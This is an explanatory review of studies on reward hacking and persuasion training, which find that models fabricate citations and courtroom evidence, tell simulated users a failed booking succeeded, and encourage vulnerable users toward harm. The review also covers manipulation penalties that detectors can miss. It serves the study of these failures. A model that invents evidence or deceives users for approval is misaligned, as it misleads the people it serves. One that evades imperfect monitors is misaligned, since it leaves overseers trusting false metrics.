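A citation can make a claim look well supported even if the cited work does not exist. Rewarding that appearance might teach models to invent references. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in a pre-registered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The main experiment used three families of open models, each at four stages from the raw pretrained model to the finished assistant. All 12 versions answered 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine under four prompts. The experiment then used databases and a judge model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

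When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models but fell from 9% to under 1% in pretrained models. When the prompt asked for a similarly long answer without mentioning citations, the share in post-trained models was 45%, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

The pretrained models seldom cited anything, so their low rates aren't a sign of honesty. Naboulsi later added three more models, including a pretrained version of Qwen2.5-72B. Its rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's. The rise in the post-trained models barely changed.

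Fabrication increased about as fast on questions about famous works as on questions about real works that few people cite. Naboulsi had made the more specific prediction that, if rewards encourage fabrication, it would increase most on the rarely cited works, because a model would probably not know them and would be most likely to invent references. The original design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The enlarged design had an 83% chance and still detected no such effect, and the estimated increase was slightly larger for famous works.

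The timing also fits the theory poorly. Most of the rise in fabrication had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and earns no reward. Later training on preferences and rewards added comparatively little.

To see whether a careless evaluator would favour the fabricating models, Naboulsi trained a simple judge on four surface features of citations: how many there were, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors and the publications sounded plausible. It preferred the finished assistant's answer to the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The judge was rewarding quantity, and convincing scholarly detail made almost no difference. (Naboulsi added the comparison at equal counts after seeing the data.)

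The paper answers the question in its title with "possibly, but not proven". Nobody changed a reward during training to measure the effect on citations. A model that had merely learned to follow instructions would also supply references on request, whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi declines to claim that the models were deceiving anyone, or that the results apply to the leading commercial models, none of which were tested.

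The result about quantity is still useful to the insurer, because a reward that gives credit for each supporting figure will score a reply higher if it includes the invented figure of 68% of homes, however clumsily the assistant presents it.

### What helps raters

One remedy is to ask for separate ratings. Wu and Aji had their judges compare the answers again on accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, a true answer with bad grammar had an expected score of only 37% against a well-written one with several major errors. This rose to 78% when GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

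Separate ratings did not help the crowd workers spot errors. Even when they judged only accuracy, a short correct answer had an expected score of 51% against a short answer with several major errors. A separate question about accuracy helps only judges who can recognise the error. People also let their general impression of a response affect their ratings of its individual qualities. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with a different question, crowd workers rated it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed.

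Access to sources should help more, and it seems to have done so for Naboulsi's judge model. Database searches alone agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Adding the judge model, which could search the web and open pages, raised agreement to 96%. That is only 8 points more than a judge would have scored by approving everything, because 88% of the citations were real. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system scored 72%, compared with 55% for approving everything, and it caught 78% of the fabrications.

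A model judge with access to sources also needs monitoring. Midway through the study, the share of citations that the model judged without a recorded check rose from about 2% to 13%, and it began to call more citations fabricated. Its checking later recovered, but its verdicts stayed harsh. Naboulsi found no clear sign that this had distorted the main comparisons, but an insurer that relied on such a judge would have to re-test it regularly against hand-checked answers.

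Access to a source helps people little if they don't have time to read it. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the whole passage but only three minutes, and they accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in that time. More time presumably helps, since the answers treated as correct came from other readers who had no time limit. But the team never varied the limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

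Wu and Aji's experts favored correct answers more strongly than crowd workers did, but the effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of effort. Against an answer with several major errors, the correct answer had an expected score of 83% with experts and 59% with crowd workers. But the experts took about two minutes over each comparison, while the crowd workers could answer after 20 seconds. The experts were also chosen for having a master's degree and good English, not for knowing the subject. With one minor error, they did hardly better than the crowd workers, at 54% against 52%, and a single wrong figure is the kind of error an insurance customer most needs someone to catch.

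## What happens when a model is trained to change minds?

If readers hardly notice one wrong figure, a model rewarded for changing their minds risks little by inventing one. The persuasion claim is that training on such a reward makes models invent figures more often. Testing this requires a task in which an observer can tell invented facts from real ones. Wei and colleagues built theirs from the records of the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court.

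### A prosecutor rewarded for changing the juror's mind

The 1,221 cases date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a short account of the charge and a numbered list of evidence. The prosecutor model receives both, while the juror model receives only the account and the prosecutor's arguments. The prosecutor writes three arguments of about 500 words each, and after each one the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty.

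The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and the juror was a larger model from the same developer. Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. The reward for each game was

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1 × r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start and μ₃ is the probability after the third argument. The difference between them is the belief shift. The format score r_f encouraged the prosecutor to set out its reasoning and its argument in the required layout. Training also included a small KL penalty.

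Some jurors were neutral and started at 0.5. Others were "stubborn": they started at 0.1 and were told to require overwhelming proof. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn jurors by an average of 0.49, to a probability of 0.59. After 100 training steps, it shifted them by 0.86, to 0.96. Qwen3-8B's average shift rose from 0.37 to the same 0.86.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the prosecutor invented evidence in nearly every game against a stubborn juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one. A neutral juror can shift by only 0.5, so real evidence may often have been enough to earn most of the reward. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game also rose by more than 25%. These increases occurred even though the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

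One printed example is the trial of two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained prosecutor relied mostly on the real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror's estimated probability of guilt rose to 0.45, and its explanation was that there was still no confession or eyewitness to the theft.

In the second round, the prosecutor produced a confession. It described a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell," and a surveillance video from a public house, with times given to the minute. Neither is on the evidence list, and the case is from before 1913, when surveillance video did not yet exist.

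The note fits the rest of the argument well because it connects the defendant to the clothes and the bed. An evaluator who scored only coherence might therefore prefer the argument with the note. The juror had also told the prosecutor which piece of evidence was missing. A customer who tells the insurer's assistant "I'd be more interested if I knew my neighbours were claiming" likewise reveals what evidence is missing.

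The format score did nothing to prevent this. A false argument can follow the required layout as easily as a true one. Once a model always gets the layout right, every attempt receives the same format score, so the score no longer affects which attempts training favours.

Both trained models also made substantially more fabricated claims in two tasks outside their training, and for Qwen3-8B the number more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on energy levels.

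### Why inventing evidence paid

The set-up made lying unusually effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that anything it revealed was "always true". The juror had no evidence list to check and heard no defence lawyer. If it followed its instructions, it had to accept the handwritten note as genuine. The experiment therefore tests what a model learns when lying carries no penalty.

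The insurer's customer is in a similar position because she can't see the claims records for her street. But nobody has assured her that everything the assistant says is true, and she may discover a lie later. A reward based on her final satisfaction, or on cancellations, might therefore penalise some lies that the courtroom reward could not.

The strategy correlations described earlier came from 8,800 games. Wei and colleagues used a plain prompt, a prompt that described all 42 strategies and prompts that each allowed only one of them. (Those 44 prompts, with two prosecutor models and 100 test cases, make 8,800.) For each strategy k they calculated

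r_k = Corr(x̃ᵢₖ, ỹᵢ).

Here xᵢₖ is 1 if strategy k appears in game i and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is the juror's final probability of guilt. The tildes mean that the team first subtracted the part of each quantity that the case and the combination of prompt and model could explain. This keeps a strategy from looking effective just because the prosecutor used it in cases with strong evidence.

Logical appeal and false information were both associated with larger shifts, so the reward encouraged the prosecutor to argue well and to lie. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever successful tactic is easiest to find and exploit. In this game, the prosecutor may also lie simply because it can always invent more evidence when the real evidence runs out.

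The correlations don't establish that each tactic caused the shift. Belief coercion includes telling the juror what probability to hold, and a prosecutor may be more likely to do that once the juror already agrees. In a forgery case, for example, the juror's probability of guilt had already reached 0.92 before a trained Qwen3-8B declared that it was "98% or higher".

### Deception or failure to recognise a fabrication?

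To test whether a model recognises its own fabrications, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor at each of three points: before training, halfway through and at the end. All three versions of the prosecutor then assessed each claim, both on its own and partway through a replay of the game, when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

Later fabrications were easier to recognise, which fits the impression that they had become cruder. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. All versions made more mistakes when they saw the game than when they saw only the case. The team concludes that some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination.

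Both signs of hallucination have other possible explanations. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to anything would also appear to be getting worse at recognizing false claims. And when the judge asks the question during the game, the model may be lying when it says "true", because training has rewarded it for convincing that judge. Including real evidence among the claims would help with the first problem, but the second is harder to solve by questioning the model.

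The distinction affects which safeguards the insurer can rely on. If training makes an assistant worse at recognising what it has made up, asking it to check its replies becomes less useful just when they most need checking.

### How far the courtroom results can be trusted

Using the same model as juror and auditor is less of a problem for counts of fabricated claims than for counts of vaguer tactics, because the auditor had the evidence list and the juror did not. The auditor also had fairly strict instructions to count only specific inventions, such as a named person, object, document or date, and to leave out bad inferences and anything doubtful.

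It did not always follow those rules. The rules exclude statements that something is absent from the record, such as "no witness saw", but Wei and colleagues' example of an extracted fabrication is the statement that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing.

The team had doctoral students in natural language processing review the auditor model's verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of them, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81 (1 is perfect). But seeing the verdicts may have made the students more likely to agree. The sample also included no models trained on the belief-shift reward alone, the setup that produced the sixfold increase. Half of the models had received no reinforcement learning, and the other half had trained with a penalty on misaligned strategies. The students checked whether a strategy appeared, not how many claims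 were fabricated, and no second model repeated the audit.

Even so, auditor error is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The increase was large, and the printed examples are hard to dispute. Besides the note and the video, they include a forensic document examiner, bank transfers and a recorded confession, none of which is on the evidence list.

It is much less certain that people would respond as the juror did. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with what happened to real people. Every model tested agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Such a juror could reward official-looking evidence more than a human juror would. *Learning to Persuade Exposes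 How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) suggests in its title that a juror model may also be too easy to persuade.

The prosecutors were also far smaller than the models companies now sell. The pattern was similar in a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, and a second juror from another developer, DeepSeek, gave similar results in tests of possible remedies. Neither result is strong evidence about the largest models, which may be better at both persuading with real evidence and inventing evidence that an auditor would miss.

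### Sales pitches, campaign messages and news posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded a different kind of success and found much smaller changes. Their models turned Amazon descriptions of electronics into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. A model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who commented on the messages and picked one.

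El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience picked. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's comments. A judge model then compared new messages with the source material and flagged false or misleading ones. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50% when the audience chose between its messages and the untrained model's.

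| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Fault measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

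The faults became more common in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The false details were often small. A pitch for a watch case described it as soft, flexible silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, while the news article reported at least 78. Either detail would be hard to catch without the source.

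Relative increases make these results sound more dramatic than they are. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7% with rejection fine-tuning, compared with 5.9 points and 14.0% with text feedback. The "sales" are simulated customers' choices between two pitches. The untrained Qwen model misrepresented only about 9 products in 1,024, so a difference of a few pitches can produce a large percentage change.

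El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is evidence that a gain with a simulated audience can carry over to a human one, but not that deceit produced the gain. Misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the win rate would have risen by only about 0.3 points. By this count, almost all of the improvement came from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing.

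The training was milder than in the courtroom, because each model was trained once to imitate the winners instead of going through repeated rounds of trial and reward. That may be one reason false claims stayed rare. Because they were rare, a company could run similar training, see better sales and find nothing wrong in a small sample of pitches.

El and Zou also count populist rhetoric as a harm, and it became more common in both models' output. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that were populist rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. In one example, a warning about the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution replaced the phrase "defender of our Constitution". Such language may be inflammatory, but it is a weaker example of manipulation than an invented product feature, because a reader can recognise it as a partisan attack and reject it.

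### Thumbs up from users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for a simulated user's approval, given as a thumbs up or thumbs down. They did not ask it to change minds. Such feedback is attractive for training because developers can collect it from real customers for free.

They started from Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on its own rated conversations. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give a thumbs down if the assistant mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to discourage the user from making the trip, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

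Here the deception is a way to get approval. The user is pleased because she believes she has a ticket, and she gives her rating before she reaches the airport. An insurance assistant rated at the end of each chat would have a similar incentive to tell a customer that her claim had gone through when it had not.

In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and gave them backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain only two with gameable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of containing none.

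The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn in training to identify users who would reward it for encouraging them to harm themselves, if such users exist and their messages reveal it. It doesn't measure how many real users would do this, because the researchers made up both the users' vulnerability and the clues to it. The trained models often did no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

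Williams and colleagues also let the trained models write private reasoning before they replied. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever training had rewarded. This resembles the courtroom finding that prosecutor models became worse at recognising their own fabrications after training. In both cases, a model's account of its behaviour is poor evidence of whether that behaviour was acceptable.

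### Belief change in real people

The training rewards described so far all came from simulated audiences, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used data from real people. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models.

To make the models more persuasive, the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one that this reward model scored highest. This method leaves the persuading model unchanged but, like training, favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

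On open models, it increased the average persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points. The effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as that of GPT-4o as OpenAI released it in August 2024. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average. Fine-tuning open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, likewise found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. An insurer or a campaign that can't afford a leading model could therefore still use persuasion training.

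Hackenburg and colleagues then used language models and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. They report that where special training and prompting increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy. This is the best evidence that the tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy extends beyond simulated jurors and customers.

The false claims may have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. A model that needs that many facts will probably include some it has less confidence in, and readers may be responding to the number of facts rather than to the false ones in particular. In the 2026 debate experiments,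 the number of accurate claims was also closely correlated with persuasion, which is consistent with this explanation.

The number of claims doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of choosing replies by predicted shift, though. Across prompts, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Choosing replies this way added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation on open models. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest must come from other qualities of the chosen replies, which could include manipulation but also relevance or a clearer argument.

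Inaccuracy is also a broader category than manipulation. A model that gives an outdated unemployment figure has made a false statement, but it may have had no more incentive to give that figure than the correct one. The courtroom count is narrower because it covers only invented evidence, but it comes from a much more artificial setting.

### Form, approval and belief shift

The four main experiments are easy to confuse because they all rewarded success with an audience, but they measured different kinds of success.

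| Experiment | What earned a higher score | What the score measured | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A higher probability of guilt, plus correct layout | Belief shift, with a small term for form | A simulated juror |
| El and Zou | Being the message that most of the audience picked | Approval | 20 simulated people |
| Williams and colleagues | A thumbs up | Approval | Simulated users |
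| Hackenburg and colleagues | A larger predicted change of opinion | Belief shift | A reward model trained on conversations with people |

None of the experiments rewarded fluency or coherence by itself, so they are evidence for the persuasion claim but do not test the fluency claim. The courtroom format score is the only reward term for form, and it measures layout rather than writing quality. Approval is a mixed case, because an audience may pick a message for its style, its content or both. If a developer calls an approval reward a "quality score", that reward can still create an incentive to deceive, even if nobody meant to train a persuader.

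The courtroom runs that penalized misaligned strategies are the closest thing to a control with the same amount of training on an unrelated reward. In those runs, a similar training procedure made the strategies less common, which suggests that the content of the reward matters and that further training alone does not explain the fabrications.

### Success without more deception

Training for success with an audience does not always make a model less truthful. Llama's social media posts became more popular with El and Zou's first audience while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Rejection fine-tuning also lowered that share, to 6.6%.

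El and Zou then repeated their training with a second simulated audience, defined by details such as age, income and education instead of personal biographies. The trained models again won more often, by an average of 3.7 to 7.4 points depending on the task and training method. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by an average of 18.0%, and populism by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three combinations of model and training method.

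El and Zou suggest that some false or dangerous messages appeal to particular worldviews and experiences, which the second audience's profiles did not include. This fits the covariance argument, in which a reward increases deception only if deceptive messages tend to score higher. In rejection fine-tuning, if false posts lose to accurate ones more often than they win, they make up a smaller share of the winners, and a model that imitates the winners should write fewer of them. Comparing how often Llama's false and accurate posts won before training would show whether this happened.

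## Can a training objective reward persuasion without rewarding manipulation?

The courtroom prosecutors invented evidence because they were rewarded for how far they moved the juror's belief, regardless of how they moved it. Researchers still build persuasion rewards this way. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade simulated listeners on subjects such as health care and financial advice. After each message, a program asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. The persuader earned credit when the answers moved towards "yes" and a bonus if the listener accepted. A judge model also scored its strategy. No part of the reward checked whether the persuader's claims were true. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of 120 test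 scenarios, compared with 35.8% after the same training without the questions.

A developer who wants a model to persuade without lying could penalise manipulation, set a limit on it, reward only belief changes towards the truth, or use a reward model that separates style from content. Each of these requires another measurement in addition to belief shift.

### Penalties and limits

The most direct remedy is to subtract something for manipulation. Let J be the belief shift in a conversation, and let m be 1 if the persuader manipulated and 0 if it didn't. The reward is then

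R = J − λm,

where λ is the size of the penalty. A person or, more realistically, a judge model has to determine m for every training conversation. The penalty must also outweigh what manipulation earns.

In the earlier example of four kinds of insurance reply, rewarding form and persuasion together raised the manipulative share M from 30% to 54%. Each manipulative reply scored one point more than the equally polished honest one. With a penalty, the odds of manipulation under training pressure β are

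M / (1 − M) = (0.3 / 0.7) × exp(β(1 − λ)).

A penalty of 0.5 slows the rise, but the share of manipulative text still reaches 41% at β = 1. A penalty of 1 cancels the advantage and keeps the share at 30% under any pressure. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 14% at β = 1.

These figures assume a perfect detector. Suppose instead that half of the manipulative replies use invented deadlines, which the detector catches, and half use invented statistics, which it misses.

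| Training (β = 1) | True manipulative share | Share the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% |
| No penalty | 54% | 27% |
| Penalty of 2, detector misses half | 40% | 5% |

Manipulation has risen by a third, but an insurer relying on the detector would conclude that training had cut it by two-thirds, from 15% of replies to 5%. A larger penalty would remove the remaining deadlines but leave the statistics, so at this pressure at least 37% of replies would still be manipulative.

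A detector can also flag too much. If it flags every mention of a deadline, the assistant will learn not to tell customers about real ones.

A limit, or hard constraint, puts the same measurement to a different use. The developer maximises the average of J subject to

average of m ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of manipulation. Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion in much this way, as the largest belief shift that keeps an alignment score above a set level. The developer chooses the rate directly instead of guessing which penalty will produce it. (In the four-reply example, holding manipulation to 5% at β = 1 takes a penalty of about 3.1.) If ε is zero, the developer simply rejects every reply that the detector flags. Yu and colleagues did something similar when they gave credit for good writing only if a reward model found no unsupported claims.

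Williams and colleagues tried this kind of filter on the chatbots they trained on user approval. A judge model vetoed conversations in which the user had approved of a problematic reply, so that training didn't treat them as good examples. The veto helped only partly. The booking assistant had learned to lie under ordinary training, and with the veto it learned subtler ways to nudge users away from booking. Mixing standard safety examples into the training also helped only partly.

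The simulated listener could also act as the detector. Liu and colleagues suggest asking it whether it feels pressured and lowering the reward if it answers yes, though they haven't tested this. The question could catch nagging and guilt trips, but it would miss the statement that 68% of homes in the street had claimed, because a customer who believes that figure feels informed, not pressured. It might also penalize a reminder of a real deadline.

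A persuader can also learn to improve listeners' answers without achieving the goal. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on their three questions, listeners' final answers were just as favourable, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%.

### Rewarding only movement towards the truth

Another approach gives credit for changing a belief only if the change brings the listener closer to the facts. It needs a list of relevant facts and a way to read the listener's beliefs about them. Let φᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the probability that the listener gives it. The listener's distance from the truth is the sum of |φᵢ − bᵢ| over the list. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, define

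belief misalignment = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / n,

where n is the number of messages from the persuader. A positive value means that the listener ended up further from the truth, so a developer can use the measure as a penalty.

Suppose the insurer's list has three statements: the cover pays up to £5,000 (true), the customer pays the first £150 of each claim (true), and the price ends at midnight (false). A customer who has no idea which are true gives each a probability of 0.5, so her distance from the truth is 1.5. The table shows how three one-message answers might change her beliefs.

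| Answer | £5,000 limit | £150 excess | Midnight deadline | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and honest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Mentions only the £5,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Invents the deadline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

The selective answer scores worse than the full one even though it contains no false statement. Checking each claim separately could not distinguish the two. But this scoring works only if the excess is on the list, since otherwise the assistant would get no credit for mentioning it.

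The measure also ignores how the listener came to believe something. The health chatbot's invented 80% success rate might convince a smoker that quitting is worthwhile. If the list included that true belief but not the false success rate, the measure would reward the chatbot for lying.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that, across 60 dialogues between language models, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.67 for a judge model's count of deceptive messages. A measure that counted belief change in any direction reached 0.74, so accounting for the truth improved the correlation only modestly in this small sample.

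They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the house seller in the task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. Both scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and the task reward measures how well the seller did its job.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version of the model (ordinary assistant training) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Base model, before this training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
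| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained for task success and low deception | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for low deception | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The paper's headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. The original measure can be negative, so the percentage depends on how the researchers rescaled it and doesn't mean 77.6% fewer lies. The reduction is also relative to the Instruct version, a separate model, and is 74% relative to the base model that they trained.

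Abdulhai and colleagues say that this did not significantly reduce performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not be the cause, because another copy that they trained for task reward alone also scored only 0.40. Something else about the training may have hurt the sellers. The run that did best on honesty also appears, from its label, to have had no reward for persuading the buyer. The version with both aims, which used a different training method, is closer to what the insurer needs, and its misalignment score was 0.29. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues did slightly better and did not lower task reward.

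The seller was trained and tested on the same measure, and a language model supplied the listener's beliefs. A seller could therefore have scored well by learning to influence that model's stated beliefs without informing a real buyer.

### Separating style from content

Instead of measuring manipulation, a developer can try to remove the part of the reward that comes from style. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for raters' preference for long answers. They gave a reward model two outputs, or heads: r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training made the sum of the two predict which reply people preferred, while an extra term to minimise,

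|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

pushed the length head to follow the number of tokens L and the quality head to ignore it. (ρ is the correlation.) They then discarded the length head and trained the language model on r_Q alone.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some bias toward longer replies may have remained, because when people had preferred the shorter reply, the new reward model scored that reply higher 45% of the time, up from 39% but still below chance.

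Separate heads could help if an assistant invents details to make its answers longer. They would not help in the four-reply example, where the persuasion score causes the whole increase. A developer could add a head for manipulation and then discard it, but training that head would require labelled examples of manipulation, and the developer could use the same examples to train a detector and penalize the manipulation it finds.

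By the covariance argument, a reward uncorrelated with manipulation leaves the share of manipulative replies roughly where it started, while a large enough penalty on manipulation reduces it. The correlation can return as training changes the model's replies. *ODIN* makes the same point about length.

*ODIN* left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Wei and colleagues cite several later attempts to address them, including two 2026 papers on rewards that use rubrics (written lists of criteria). Other methods change the instructions during training instead of the reward. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell a model to misbehave while it trains so that it behaves better afterwards.

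### Three remedies in the courtroom

Wei and colleagues studied prosecutor models that fabricated more when trained with a reward for shifting beliefs. They tested guidance with clean examples, a penalty, and training to recognise fabrications.

For guidance, they put definitions of all 42 persuasion strategies in the prompt and marked the 11 misaligned ones as forbidden. For clean examples, they generated arguments for 200 of the training cases and kept 614 games in which the auditor model found no forbidden strategy. They then fine-tuned the prosecutor to imitate those games, a method called distillation. The games came from the untrained prosecutor in one version and from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, in another.

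Before any reinforcement learning, guidance alone reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and 14% for the 8-billion one. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples to the guidance raised these reductions to 45% and 16%. But the prosecutors quickly returned to misaligned strategies when training rewarded only belief shift, though those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed less misaligned than the others at the same stage.

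The trial of Samuel Harvey, for assaulting an attorney called Tawney in 1849, suggests why guidance was not enough. In its reasoning before the last argument, the model acting as prosecutor listed what it would avoid, starting with false claims. It then presented a letter by Tawney's secretary that is not in the evidence. It also carelessly described this invented letter as a threat by Harvey, although the words it quoted are a warning to him.

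The penalty worked better. The team changed the reward to

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1 × r_f − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies in the game),

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the belief shift and r_f the format score, as before. All of these prosecutors also had the guidance in their prompts. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

| Prosecutor | Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
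|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | −60.5% | +48.5% |

With the penalty, the prosecutors became both more persuasive and less misaligned, which a belief-shift reward alone had not achieved. The best versions had a trade-off between persuasion and misalignment comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and the models also used fewer misaligned strategies in the house-selling and nutrition tasks. But persuasion increased much less than it had without the penalty. With a plain prompt and no penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

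Coercive strategies, such as dictating the verdict, fell more than distortive ones, such as inventing evidence. This may be partly due to the size of the penalty. Suppose a stubborn juror holds a probability of 0.45 after hearing the real evidence, and an invented confession would raise it to 0.95. The lie adds 0.5 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.3, so lying still increases the reward. Telling the juror what probability to hold may add much less than 0.3.

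The penalty also depends only on whether a strategy appears in a game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim, which the auditor already counts, would fix this.

The last remedy was to have the prosecutors practise labelling claims as true or false while they trained on belief shift. The claims included real evidence, the same evidence reworded or with one detail changed, and fabrications from earlier games. Fabrications averaged fewer than 10 words and real items more than 30, so without the altered items a model could have told them apart by length. The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used misaligned strategies about as often as prosecutors trained without the labelling.

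The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving the prosecutors' ability to spot fabrications. The insurer's assistant may therefore still use a false deadline if doing so increases its reward, even if it can identify one when asked.

### When the auditor also grades the result

In the main courtroom experiments, one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, set the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. A penalty favours any argument the auditor doesn't flag, whether it is honest or contains something the auditor missed. Because the same model did the counting, the reductions of 55% to 72% could reflect both honest arguments and missed strategies. In the insurance example with the faulty detector, an apparent fall of two-thirds was actually a rise.

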